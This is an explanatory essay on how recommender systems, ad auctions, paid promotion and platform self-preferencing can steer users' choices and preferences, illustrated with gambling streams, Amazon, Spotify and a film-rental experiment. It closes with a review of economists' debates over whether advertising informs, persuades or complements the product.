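# Advertising and Persuasion in Recommender Systems: When Influence Works Against Users' Interests

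## What recommenders, advertisers and users each want

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and ranks items for a particular user. The items may be videos, posts, songs, hotels or products. Recommenders choose what appears in Facebook's feed, on YouTube's home page and in the suggestions under a product in an online shop, and which headphones an AI assistant names when someone asks it what to buy. People rely on these systems because the catalogues are too long to read. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) points out that people faced with a very large choice use shortcuts, such as taking whatever ranks highest, and readily follow suggestions.

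Whoever sets the order of recommendations has some influence over what users choose, and sellers will pay for a share of that influence. An item is sponsored if a payment has influenced its placement or description. Users are glad to find many sponsored items, but the same system can also lead them to things they would have been better off without, and the two outcomes often look alike in the data.

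### How a recommender works

The large platforms keep much of their code and data private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common outline pieced together from company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. The basic outline has three steps.

To gather candidates, the system drops items that break the platform's rules, then narrows the rest with a quick, rough model. YouTube goes from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Facebook starts with a smaller pool, the posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and narrows it to about 500, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

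**Predict the response.** For each candidate, further models estimate how likely this user is to click, comment, share, keep watching or scroll past. Engineers train these models on records of what users did before. In collaborative filtering, a widely used method, if Ann and Ben both liked two films and Ann also liked a third that Ben has not seen, the system predicts that Ben will probably like it too. The inputs can be very detailed. For example, Meta lists the number of seconds a user spent on status updates in the past 14 days and the number of times she quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week.

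**Order by score.** The system combines the predictions into one number per item and sorts. In its simplest form the number is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The weights a company chooses for likes and comments can change which post ranks higher, even when nothing about the user changes. In an invented example, one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and a second has a 4% chance of each. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the second post ranks higher, with a score of 0.24 to 0.15. If they count equally, the first ranks higher, with 0.11 to 0.08.

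Engagement is the name for these measured responses, including clicks, viewing time and purchases, and "optimizing for engagement" means ranking by such a formula. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform uses engagement alone. Companies also penalize low-quality news, give negative weight to signs of annoyance, and reorder the top of the list so that it does not show five versions of one story. But the basic structure has lasted. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that X published its feed-ranking code in January 2026. The notes to that code, xAI's *x algorithm*, again describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

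Platforms often use a separate system to choose advertisements. Facebook does this, then mixes the ads with ordinary posts in the feed, so users see both in a single list.

The user's response then goes back into the training data, and Fletcher and colleagues describe how this feedback loop can make an error grow. Suppose the system suggests a popular product because it has more data on popular products, and the user accepts. The system treats her acceptance as further evidence for that product, even if she would have preferred a hundred others had she known about them.

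### Who gains what

The people and companies around a recommender each want something from it, and its scoring formula determines how much each of them gets. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi sort them into users, providers, the system (meaning the platform's own interests) and society at large, which bears side effects such as the spread of false claims about vaccines. For questions about advertising, it helps to split providers into creators, who make what people watch and read, and sellers or advertisers, who want a sale.

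Users spend less time searching and find things they would never have found by themselves. The platform earns revenue from advertisers who buy users' attention, from commissions on sales or from subscriptions. Sellers gain customers. Creators gain an audience, which brings them donations, sponsorships and fees for referring viewers to shops.

Platforms' and users' interests often align. A shop that suggests useless things loses customers, and good recommendations can increase a platform's profit. But a dating service that finds someone a perfect match may lose a subscriber, so, as Milano and colleagues observe, a perfect match can be worth less to the platform than a middling one. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) says the recommendation process ends with the items "most advantageous to a platform's goals". Whether those items are also best for the user depends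 on what the goals are.

The roles can also overlap, as they clearly do in gambling streams, which are live broadcasts of people playing online slots or casino games for real money. *The experiences and engagement patterns of young adults* (Hughes, Torrance and colleagues, 2025) reports that casinos often give streamers money to gamble with and a share of the revenue from viewers who arrive through their links, so the creator is also the advertiser's salesman. Platform and advertiser can be closely linked too. *Live Streaming Gambling* (Johnson and Jackson, 2024) describes the ownership of Kick, one of the main sites for such streams, as "tightly entangled" with that of the online casino Stake.

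### Preference, interests and welfare

To judge whether a recommender works for or against its user, we need to distinguish what she wants from what is good for her. Her preferences are how she ranks the available options at a given time, as far as her choices or answers reveal it. Her interests are what is good for her, and user welfare is how well those interests are served. Preferences and interests often agree, but someone who ranks another episode above sleep at one in the morning may be ranking against her own interests. Accounts of what makes something good for a person differ, and some tie it closely to what she prefers, or would prefer if well informed.

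Much of the engineering literature avoids the issue by treating the job as predicting what the user prefers and supplying it. Milano and colleagues trace this approach to an idea close to what economists call revealed preference, the view that a person's choices show what she values. They object that it takes too little account of where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on the setting. Fletcher and colleagues assume stable preferences for most of their analysis, but concede that a recommender can reshape them, so a user may rank items differently from one day to the next partly because of what the system showed her.

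If the recommender helps form the preferences it then satisfies, satisfying them is weaker evidence that it serves the user.

### Steering, belief change and preference shift

Suppose a woman opens a streaming app to watch a documentary about the deep sea. A casino has paid for the spot at the top of the screen, which shows a live broadcast of a cheerful man playing online slots. She taps it and watches for an hour.

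So far this may only be steering, which means changing which option a person picks by changing what she sees or how someone describes it. Her preferences may not have changed. She would have watched the documentary if the app had put it first, and the next evening, when the app does, she watches it. She loses an hour at most, and sometimes she loses nothing, because the stream was more fun than the film.

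During that hour the man wins a lot, and she comes away believing that the game pays out more often than it does. Nobody has to lie to change her belief this way, because a lucky player's results are a poor sample of what players can expect. Some streams may be very poor samples. Cecilia D'Anastasio, Olivia Solon and Leon Yin compared the luck of 25 streamers on Stake over 1,500 hours of footage for Bloomberg Businessweek, in an analysis summarized by FlowingData's *Unusual luck for streamers in the crypto casino Stake* (2026). According to Complex, the rapper Drake, whom a lawsuit describes as a paid promoter of the casino, won big twice as much as the next-luckiest streamer. Stake called the finding "categorically incorrect". The chat around a stream can also mislead viewers. Johnson and Jackson regularly found superstitions about winning and losing streaks in the chat windows, from both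 viewers and streamers.

A month later, she has a free evening and no stream is being promoted to her. She looks for a stream anyway, and she no longer wants to watch the documentary. This lasting change in how she ranks her options is a preference shift.

Belief change and preference shift can overlap, because a false belief about the odds may have moved gambling up her ranking. One way to tell them apart is to correct the belief. If she learns the true odds and loses interest, the false belief was causing her interest. If she knows that the casino wins in the long run and still wants to play, something else about her has changed. The remedies also differ, since changing the order on the screen undoes steering and accurate information undoes a false belief, but neither may do much about a new taste.

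There is limited evidence on how often the last step happens with gambling streams. Johnson and Jackson surveyed 359 viewers, and more said watching had made them more inclined to gamble than less inclined, though "no change" tied for the most common answer. Hughes and colleagues interviewed 15 regular viewers in the UK, aged 18 to 24, all of whom had gambled in the past year. They reported using streams to ease an urge to gamble, but also feeling the urge grow as they watched. Both studies rely on viewers' own accounts of how watching affected them, with no comparison group of similar people who had not watched, and people already drawn to gambling are more likely to watch.

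The promoted stream at the top of the screen is a possible route into gambling, but the survey suggests it is not the usual one. Most of the surveyed viewers first heard of gambling streams from friends or on other websites. Few found them through a recommendation from Twitch, the largest live-streaming site, and only one through a recommendation from Kick.

### What clicks and purchases leave open

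The platform's records of that evening would show a tap, an hour of viewing and perhaps a deposit at the casino. The recommendation was a success by the usual measures. The records would be the same if she had been a contented occasional gambler who was pleased to find a new streamer.

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) stresses that clicks are free to the user while purchases cost money. Purchases are therefore firmer evidence than clicks in one respect, since they at least show that the buyer thought the item worth its price when she paid. Economists call the gap between the value a buyer places on something and the price she pays her consumer surplus. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement for a jacket and buys it for $60. Perhaps she was already looking for such a jacket and valued it at $80, so she is $20 better off and the advertisement saved her an afternoon of searching.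 Or perhaps she valued it at only $50 until the advertisement raised her valuation to $80, in which case she gained $20 by her new valuation but lost $10 by her old one. The sale looks the same in both cases, and sales data can't settle which valuation ought to count. (Economic theories of advertising divide on roughly this point, some treating it as information and others as persuasion.) She might also have bought the jacket without any advertisement, in which case the advertisement neither helped nor harmed her.

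Viewing time has the same weakness. YouTube's suggestions once favored videos with many views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. The company then moved to favoring time watched, as it explained in an early blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Time watched can also mislead, and Google's guidance for engineers, *Scoring*, warns about overly long content as well as click-bait. YouTube now also surveys viewers about their satisfaction, Search Engine Journal reports. Surveys are an improvement because they can identify time that viewers regret spending. But viewers answer them after the recommender has had its effect, so someone whose tastes have shifted toward gambling streams may sincerely report being very satisfied with them.

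*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls engagement "only a crude proxy" for what users get out of a recommendation, and shows in a mathematical model that ranking by engagement can leave users considerably worse off. The model doesn't establish how large this loss is on any actual platform. In the same model, a patient platform that mixes a few risky but potentially very rewarding items in with the popular ones comes close to the best achievable result for users and for engagement at once. If this holds for real systems, some of the harm to users comes from measuring the wrong thing rather than from a deep conflict between their interests and the company's.

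"Any recommender policy will have some influence on user preferences", according to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), and that includes policies nobody designed to persuade. Even a plain list of the newest posts shows people some things and hides others, and exposure shapes tastes to some degree. A rule against all influence would therefore forbid every recommender, including the good ones. The question is which influences a recommender that serves its user should avoid, and how anyone would know. The example of the woman with the deep-sea documentary shows why the second part is hard. Answering it requires some idea of what she would have watched, believed and wanted if the casino had not paid, and her viewing history does not contain that.

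## How payment changes what is recommended

The casino in the earlier example bought the top of the screen outright. Most payments work less bluntly, by adding something to an item's score. In the simplest version,

score = user value + w × payment

where user value is how well the item would serve this user, which a real platform can only estimate, and w is the weight the platform gives to money. In this invented example, three items compete for one place:

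| Item | User value | Payment | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

When the recommender puts no weight on payment (w = 0), it ranks A first. At w = 0.6 it ranks B first, and a user who takes the first item loses 1 compared with taking A. At w = 0.8 it ranks C first, and she loses 4. This is steering, because the recommender has changed her choice without changing her preferences: if asked, she would still rank A above B and B above C.

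The harm to the user increases in jumps as the weight w rises. B overtakes A at w = 0.5, and C overtakes B at w = 0.75. A platform could raise w from 0.55 to 0.7 without making the user any worse off, but raising it by another 0.1 would leave her worse off by 3. The same arithmetic applies to an AI assistant that names a single product. How well this arithmetic describes a real platform depends on where payment enters the recommendation process.

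### Auctions for advertising slots

Search engines and social networks sell advertising slots by auction, often with a new auction each time someone searches or opens a feed. The highest bid does not always win, because a platform that charges by the click earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Kocher and Arun (2026), in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, set out the usual formula for what a platform can expect to earn each time it shows an ad:

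expected revenue = chance of a click × bid per click

An ad with a bid of $2 per click and a 1% chance of being clicked is worth 2 cents to the platform each time it is shown. An ad with a bid of 50 cents and a 6% chance is worth 3 cents, so it ranks higher.

Kocher and Arun work at eBay, where some sellers pay for advertising only when an item sells. The formula then becomes the chance of a sale × the price × the ad rate, which is the share of the price the seller has agreed to pay, so a higher price raises an item's score. At a 5% ad rate, a $100 kettle that 2% of shoppers would buy earns the platform an average of 10 cents per showing, and a $40 kettle that 4% would buy earns it 8 cents. Ranked by this term alone, the $100 kettle comes first, although half as many shoppers would buy it. A ranking can include other terms, and Kocher and Arun describe one that also has to balance relevance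 and user satisfaction.

Platforms then adjust for quality. Instagram ranks ads by a "total value score" based on the bid, the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and the quality of the ad. The quality estimate draws on how often people hide the ad and on signs of sensational language or bait. Instagram does not publish the equation that combines these factors. Google also sets a minimum score. In an example from its *About Ad Rank*, seven advertisers score between 80 and −35. The three with negative scores do not appear, and only the two that score more than 40 can appear above the search results. Google will leave a slot empty rather than give it to an ad below the minimum.

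Relevance also lowers the price an advertiser pays. *Close Enough* (2022) describes Facebook's auction as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum needed to win. In the example of the two bids, the second advertiser has to match 2 cents per showing. Her ad has a 6% chance of a click, so she pays about 33 cents a click, though she was willing to pay 50. An advertiser whose ads people ignore has to bid far more for the same place.

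Multiplying the bid by the chance of a response gives users a protection that the additive formula lacks, because an ad that almost nobody would click needs an enormous bid to win. But the response in the formula is the one the advertiser pays for. Someone who struggles to stop gambling may be very likely to respond to a casino's ad, and the multiplication then gives that ad a higher score for her than for other people. The quality score helps only if it reflects the problem, which it may not, since she may never hide the ad.

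The auction also compares ads only with other ads. It can select the best of them, but the platform decides separately how many slots to sell and how high on the page to put those slots, so even a platform with an excellent auction can give ads too much of the screen.

### Paid promotion of ordinary items

Some payments influence ordinary recommendations, with no separate advertising slot. Spotify's Discovery Mode lets artists and labels choose songs to prioritize. According to Spotify's *Discovery Mode*, the company adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind Radio, Autoplay and its personalized mixes. The signal makes a song more likely to play but does not guarantee that it will.

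Artists pay nothing in advance. Spotify takes a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the app where the promotion applies. The company gave the rate as 30% in a statement to MusicTech, quoted in *Artists criticise Spotify’s Discovery feed for deducting 30% of royalties*. At that rate, streams that used to earn a song $100 earn it $70, so it needs about 43% more of them to break even. It needs fewer extra streams there if new listeners also play it elsewhere in the app, where Spotify takes no commission.

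In a letter to Spotify, the House Judiciary Committee (2021) warned of a "race to the bottom" in which artists feel forced to accept lower royalties. The musician Luca Lush called it a prisoner's dilemma in a post included in Mixmag's *Spotify under fire for 30% “exposure charge” for artists using Discovery Mode*. Each artist has a reason to join whatever the others do, but if every song gets the same boost, everyone earns less and listeners hear much the same music, because the songs are ranked roughly as before. The promotion has the most effect on what listeners hear when some artists join and others don't.

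Spotify (2021) replied that it promotes songs only to people it expects to like them, and that it cuts the promotion when many listeners skip. It also reported that its trial had increased artists' audiences by more than 40% on average. Tracking skips helps catch something like item C, which the listener would notice and dislike, but it does little to catch B. She lets a song she would rate 7 play to the end, and neither she nor Spotify finds out that an 8 would otherwise have played.

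Hearing one slightly worse song does a listener little harm. The larger effect may be on which musicians people come to know. In 2021 Spotify said that algorithmic discovery accounted for only a small percentage of all streams, but in its current description of Discovery Mode it attributes 33% of discoveries to personalized recommendations. Spotify also says that artists gain, on average, 50% more saves in the first month, which suggests that many listeners like what they hear. That figure doesn't include the effect on musicians whose songs would have played instead.

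### Platforms that favor their own products

A platform can also rank products to increase its own profit without any outside payment. Amazon receives a commission of around 15% when another company sells something on its site, but keeps all the revenue from products it sells itself, though it has to pay for the goods. It may therefore earn more by recommending one of its own products than another company's product that suits the shopper slightly better.

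*Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations* (Chen and Tsai, 2021) examined Amazon's "Frequently Bought Together" box, which suggests one or two additions to the product on the page. Chen and Tsai tracked the box across 6.7 million products and found that those Amazon itself sold were 23.6% more likely to be recommended than other products of similar price and popularity. This could be because Amazon stocks better products, so they also examined periods when Amazon ran out of a product that other sellers still offered on the same page.

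When Amazon ran out of stock of a product that other sellers still offered, the probability that it recommended the same product fell by 8 percentage points. A 20% change in price or popularity would have moved that probability by only 0.3 points. Shoppers' preference for Amazon's fast delivery probably doesn't explain the drop, because Amazon also recommended its own products more than those it stores and ships for other sellers. Recommendations did not change significantly when outside sellers started or stopped offering a product. The journal version of the study, Chen and Tsai (2024), reports the same 8-point drop.

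The evidence that this harms shoppers is less direct. Recommendations for Amazon's products led to fewer additional sales than recommendations for other sellers' products, as one would expect if some of the Amazon recommendations suited shoppers less well. Chen and Tsai did not measure what buyers thought of their purchases.

Amazon's search results show a similar bias. Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record what a panel of shoppers saw. Amazon's own brands ranked above similar products, with a boost 30% to 60% as large as the one sponsored products received. Losing a recommendation can substantially reduce a company's sales. *What's in the Box* compares Amazon's American site, which often suggests alternatives to Amazon Basics products, with its Canadian site, which systematically leaves those alternatives out. Products suggested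 in the US but not in Canada sold 11% less.

Amazon can apparently reduce the ranking advantage of its own products when it has reason to. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, studied more than 8 million search results on 22 Amazon sites. In October 2023, as competition authorities in the US and Europe increased their scrutiny, this advantage fell by more than ten positions. Other major brands' rankings did not change. Shoppers' tastes are unlikely to have changed worldwide in one month, so at least part of the earlier advantage probably came from Amazon's decisions.

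### Sponsored creators

Money can also affect a ranking without passing through the platform. When a casino pays a streamer directly, the payment influences what the streamer makes and says before the platform ranks the content, even though the ranking formula may contain no payment term.

A reviewer who planned to compare five pairs of headphones might instead make a video praising one pair because its manufacturer paid him. If people watch to the end, the recommender treats it like any other popular video. Setting w to zero has no effect here because the payment changed the video, not its score. The platform may not know about the deal.

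Disclosing the payment lets the viewer discount the praise. Without disclosure, she may take the praise for an independent opinion and come away with a false belief about the headphones. Disclosure doesn't change the video's ranking unless the platform treats sponsored videos differently.

Unlike a flat fee for making a video, a share of revenue ties a creator's pay to what viewers do afterward. A casino's revenue comes from its players' losses, so a streamer with a revenue share earns more when the viewers he sends there lose more.

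### An experiment with films on demand

To measure how much a profit-driven ranking harms users, researchers need to know how users would respond to other rankings and prices. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) studied these responses in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*. They ran a six-month experiment on more than 600,000 households with a telecommunications company that rented films through customers' televisions.

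The company added a menu called "Good Deals" to its video-on-demand screen. Each month the researchers took 45 of the company's best-selling films and showed each household a random 15 of them, in random order from left to right. They also randomly assigned households to see either the original prices or discounts averaging 25%, which lowered the price to what the film cost the company. Because position and price were both random, better films did not systematically appear further left or at higher prices.

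People were less sensitive to price when a film was in one of the first two positions. In households with the premium service, a 10% higher price meant about 3% fewer rentals for films farther to the right, but only 2.3% fewer for films in the first two positions. Households with the standard service cared more about price, with drops of about 7.6% and 6.9%. The difference between positions came from popular, highly rated and recent films, and putting an obscure film on the left did not make people more willing to pay for it.

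This creates a conflict because the company gains most from giving a prominent position to a film with a good profit margin, while viewers may gain more from seeing a cheaper one there. In the paper's mathematical model, the conflict arises only when the products' costs fall within a certain range. Outside that range, the same order is best for both. The conflict would disappear if prominence had no effect on price sensitivity, and the larger that effect is, the more viewers can lose.

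Zhang and colleagues then used the measured responses to simulate different rankings for 1,000 random sets of 15 films. Ordering the films for maximum profit gave viewers 8.44% less consumer surplus, on average, than ordering them for maximum consumer surplus. In the worst set, the loss was 28.7%. Ordering for the viewers' benefit would have reduced the company's profit by 7.17%.

The company never ran these rankings, so the 8.44% depends on the demand model as well as the experiment. Despite the number of households, the data include only 2,238 rentals from the menu. The theory also assumes that customers respond more strongly to price than these households did.

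How much a profit-maximizing ranking hurts viewers depends on what it is compared with. Companies are unlikely to offer the ranking that maximizes consumer surplus. In simulations, the profit-maximizing order gave viewers about as much surplus as common alternatives, such as listing the best-selling or highest-rated films first. A customer whose provider switched from a best-seller list to a profit-maximizing one might therefore lose nothing, although the same data could have produced a better ranking for her.

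A film's position did not noticeably change how many "likes" it received. This is some evidence that position steered people's choices without changing their tastes, but it is not strong evidence because only premium customers could give likes.

Zhang's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems*, gives a very similar figure. It simulated seven rankings with data from a randomized experiment on 300,000 video-on-demand users, and the profit-driven ranking produced 8% less consumer surplus than the one designed for consumers. This appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis, so the two figures should count as one piece of evidence.

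### What holds platforms back

A recommendation that nobody follows is worthless to the seller who paid for it, so even a platform that cares only about revenue has a reason to make useful recommendations. *Optimal Recommender System Design* (Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a shopper looking for bug spray on Amazon. She thinks each of the two available sprays is probably wrong for her, so without advice she buys neither. If Amazon gave its sponsored slot to whichever seller bid more, and the bids reflected only profit margins, she would learn nothing from the slot about which spray suits her. She would ignore it and the sellers would stop paying for it, so Amazon has to give an advantage to sprays that suit her.

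Sponsored recommendations can therefore help users find things they would otherwise have missed. Kocher and Arun report supporting evidence from eBay, where ranking auction listings by expected revenue in a live test increased revenue and significantly improved user metrics.

But the recommendations only have to be good enough for shoppers to follow them. In Lee's example, the shopper gains as much from a spray that suits her as she loses from one that doesn't, so following a recommendation is worthwhile if it is right more than half the time. Amazon may know enough to be right much more often, and still recommend some unsuitable sprays from sellers who pay well. It has even less reason to recommend well when the shopper will buy something regardless. In that case, Lee finds, a ranking that maximizes total welfare would give more weight to fit than one that maximizes revenue, and buyers would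 be better off.

In two further models, relevance does not always protect users. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), featuring a product sometimes helps a shopper by leading her straight to something she is happy to buy. But the platform can also profit from occasionally featuring a product that is worse for both the shopper and itself than another one on offer, because this gives it more influence over how she searches. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) identify conditions under which a seller's personalized recommendations reduce welfare when buyers can judge a product only after using it.

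A perfect match can also leave the buyer with little benefit if the seller knows how much she wants the product. Zhang's dissertation analyzes a seller that increasingly personalizes its recommendations. Buyers benefit at first because they spend less effort searching. Once everyone follows the recommendations, further personalization only lets the seller charge more. At the extreme, each buyer gets exactly the right product but pays the most she is willing to pay, so her consumer surplus is zero.

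Users can also learn to distrust a ranking, or stop using the service. The film experiment provides some evidence of learning. Customers were less sensitive to the prices of films in the leftmost positions during the first four months, but this effect then faded, perhaps because they had noticed that those films were no better than the rest. That would limit what a company could gain by exploiting those positions. But new customers would still have to learn this, and others may take the first film to avoid scrolling even if they know it isn't the best.

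Users have to notice that something is wrong before they leave, which is hard when they can't see what they would otherwise have been recommended. In the film simulations, customers would have had little reason to complain about a switch to the profit-maximizing ranking, since it served them about as well as the usual ones. A company worried about its reputation might promote only highly rated films. In a simulation of this policy, the share of possible surplus that viewers got from the available films under the profit-maximizing ranking rose by only about two percentage points. Total consumer surplus fell because there were fewer films to choose from.

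*Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026) models a platform whose users are free to stay away. For almost any ranking rule in the model that gives some weight to advertising, the platform can make more money and leave consumers exactly as well off by switching to a nearby rule that changes the mix of products they encounter. Consumers have no new reason to leave, and the result holds however much the platform values keeping them. In this model, the risk of losing users can stop a platform from making them worse off, but it gives the platform no reason to share the extra money with them.

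## How advertisements change what people want

An advertisement carries a message that can change what someone believes about a product or how much they want it, whereas a payment can move an item up a list without changing anyone's mind about it.

Economists of the 19th century mostly ignored advertising. Their theory assumed that buyers had fixed tastes and already knew every price and quality, so they would have no reason to respond to an ad. Real buyers do respond, and *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2007) sorts economists' explanations into three views: informative, persuasive and complementary.

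The woman in the earlier example valued a jacket at $50 before she saw an ad for it and at $80 afterward. On the informative view, she has learned something, perhaps that the jacket is waterproof. On the persuasive view, she knows nothing new about the jacket but likes it more. On the complementary view, her tastes have not changed, but the ad has supplied something that goes with the jacket, such as the prestige of wearing a well-known brand.

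### Information, persuasion or a companion good

In 1961 George Stigler argued that shops can charge different prices for the same thing because buyers don't know all the prices and finding out takes time. An ad that states a price saves them the search. It also puts pressure on expensive shops to lower their prices, because more of their customers hear about cheaper ones.

Many ads state no price and few facts. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that these ads can inform people too, especially about what he called experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. An ad for a soup reminds past buyers of it. The reminder is worth more to the company if they liked the soup, so good soups should get more advertising, and a shopper who buys the advertised one will do fairly well. Companies also have a reason to aim their ads at the people who will value the product most. Nelson found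 that companies advertise experience goods more heavily, as his theory predicts. But Bagwell notes that the line between these and other goods is somewhat arbitrary, and that a company with a poor product and very low costs may gain as much from extra sales as one with a good product.

Nicholas Kaldor objected in 1950 that the information in an ad comes from an interested party. Advertising also comes free with the product, so buyers can't show how much of it they want by paying for it separately. He concluded that most advertising persuades. Joan Robinson had written in 1933 that advertising "plays upon [the customer's] mind with studied skill". On this view, persuaded customers become loyal to a brand and care less about its price, so the seller can charge more and a newcomer has to spend heavily to win them away. The one possible benefit Kaldor allowed was that advertising can help companies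 grow large enough to produce cheaply.

Economists tried to settle the argument with industry statistics. William Comanor and Thomas Wilson studied 41 consumer-goods industries and found higher profits where companies spent a larger share of their sales revenue on advertising, which fits the persuasive view. Lester Telser found only a very weak link between advertising and domination by a few companies across 42 industries. In the food, soap and cosmetics markets he examined, heavily advertised products had less stable market shares, which suggests competition. Neither result is conclusive, partly because a company that earns a lot on each sale has more reason to advertise. Bagwell reads the whole literature as showing that no single view holds in every setting.

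The complementary view came from economists who disliked both alternatives. "Consumer preferences were thought to be either too stable or too easily manipulated," Gary Becker says in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*. In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Becker and Kevin Murphy treat an ad and its product as two goods that people consume together, like butter and bread. A person's satisfaction depends on how much of the product she has, how much advertising for it she has seen and what else she consumes. More advertising makes another unit of the product more valuable to her, but it doesn't change how she ranks the possible combinations of product, advertising and other goods.

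The ad itself can be unpleasant. Television viewers put up with commercials in exchange for free programs. Most advertising in a feed works in roughly the same way, since users accept the ads to get the posts. But people see an objectionable ad on a passing bus whether or not they get anything in return.

The complementary view is hard to test because nobody can observe the extra benefit directly. If someone buys more after seeing an ad, an economist can always suppose that the ad gave her prestige or pleasure, and purchases alone can rarely rule that out.

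On the informative view, an ad changes beliefs. On the persuasive view, it changes preferences. On the complementary view, it changes what is on offer and leaves beliefs and preferences as they were. Comparing the ad's effect with a label's can sometimes help show which view is right. If the woman would have valued the jacket at $80 after reading "waterproof" on its label, information explains the change. If the ad changes her valuation but the label doesn't, one of the other two views must be right, though it is much harder to tell which.

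### Does it matter where a want came from?

John Kenneth Galbraith used the persuasive view to criticize rich societies. *The Affluent Society* (1958) introduced what he called the dependence effect, in which the process that satisfies people's wants also creates them. People see what their neighbors own and want it too, and advertisers deliberately try to create wants. Galbraith inferred that such wants cannot be urgent. He concluded that a rich country gains little by producing more consumer goods and would do better to spend more on public services.

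The chapter *The Dependence Effect* describes an imaginary man whom demons attack every morning, making him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Anyone would approve of finding the goods that calm him. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons".

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He agreed that production creates wants, and went further than Galbraith in thinking that people probably learn all their wants, except those for food, shelter and sex, by seeing what others enjoy. But he denied that this makes the wants unimportant. If it did, literature, music and painting would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before someone had written one, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen depended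 on her having written hers. Schools even use writers' work to give children a taste for literature.

Hayek also denied that sellers control what people want. Each seller's efforts compete with those of other sellers and with the example of friends and neighbors, so no single seller can determine anyone's tastes. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a seller could do that.

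Hayek was right about the inference. Where a want came from does not show how much it matters. But it doesn't follow that every learned want is worth satisfying. The example of schools is convincing largely because most people already think that reading is good for children, and that is a judgment about the children's interests. Someone who has learned to love slot machines also picked up the taste from other people. (Philosophers have proposed tests for which acquired wants are truly a person's own.)

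A narrower version of Galbraith's point still holds. If a seller created a want, satisfying it doesn't show that the buyer is better off than she would have been with neither the want nor the product. In Galbraith's example, demons make a man want silk shirts. He is glad to get each one, but he might have been just as happy without the demons or the shirts.

Hayek's argument about control depends on people hearing from many independent sources. A recommender can weaken that protection because it may choose which sellers, reviewers and friends a user hears from, and sources selected by one company are less independent than they look. It still doesn't determine the user's wants, since she has habits, memories and acquaintances outside the app.

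### Whose tastes should count?

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman tried to solve the difficult problem of judging advertising without first deciding which tastes are the real ones.

Suppose a woman's demand for a snack is P = 10 − Q, where Q is the number of packs she buys in a month and P is what the last pack is worth to her in dollars. An ad raises her demand to P = 14 − Q, so every pack is worth $4 more to her. The price stays at $6. She buys packs until the next one is worth less than the price, so she buys 4 packs a month before the ad and 8 after it.

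Judged by her earlier tastes, the original 4 packs gave her a surplus of ½ × 4 × 4 = $8. The 4 extra packs were worth an average of $4 each to her, but she paid $6 each, so she lost $8 on them and her total surplus fell to zero.

Judged by her later tastes, the original 4 packs were worth $48 and cost $24, a surplus of $24. The 8 packs give her a surplus of ½ × 8 × 8 = $32. So the ad made her $8 worse off by her earlier tastes and $8 better off by her later ones.

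Dixit and Norman found that the choice of tastes matters much less when advertising leads the seller to raise the price. Suppose the snack has only one seller and costs $2 a pack to make. The seller's most profitable price is $6 before the ad and $8 afterward. At $8, the buyer buys 6 packs after seeing the ad.

| Consumer surplus | Before the ad: 4 packs at $6 | After, if the price stays at $6: 8 packs | After, if the price rises to $8: 6 packs |
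|---|---|---|---|
| By her earlier tastes | $8 | $0 | −$6 |
| By her later tastes | $24 | $32 | $18 |

With the price increase, she loses $14 by her earlier tastes and $6 by her later ones. The seller's profit before advertising costs rises from $16 to $36, so the seller would pay up to $20 for the ad. But before those costs, the buyer and seller together gain only $6 by her earlier tastes, or $14 by her later ones. If the ad costs $15, it is profitable for the seller but wasteful by either set of tastes.

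The seller has too strong an incentive to advertise because part of its gain is money transferred from the buyer. She would have bought 4 packs anyway and now pays $2 more for each, which moves $8 from her to the seller and creates nothing. Dixit and Norman show that any small increase in advertising that raises the price increases the seller's profit by more than society gains, whether they measure that gain by buyers' tastes before the advertising or after it. A monopolist that advertises up to the most profitable level therefore advertises too much.

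Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected that this leaves out the ad's direct effect on the buyer. Dixit and Norman use the same tastes to judge her surplus before and after the ad, so they never count the extra $4 she now gets from each pack she was already buying. Fisher and McGowan would compare her $8 surplus under her old tastes with her $18 surplus under her new ones, a gain of $10 despite the higher price. The total gain before paying for the ad is then $30. Since the seller would pay no more than $20, it might turn down a worthwhile ad. There may therefore be too little advertising, which reverses Dixit and Norman's conclusion.

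Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the extra $4 represents. Leaving out the gain would be a mistake if the ad has made the snack more enjoyable, as the complementary view suggests, but there is no gain to count if the ad has only made her overestimate the snack. Her purchases are the same in both cases, so they can't show which one is true.

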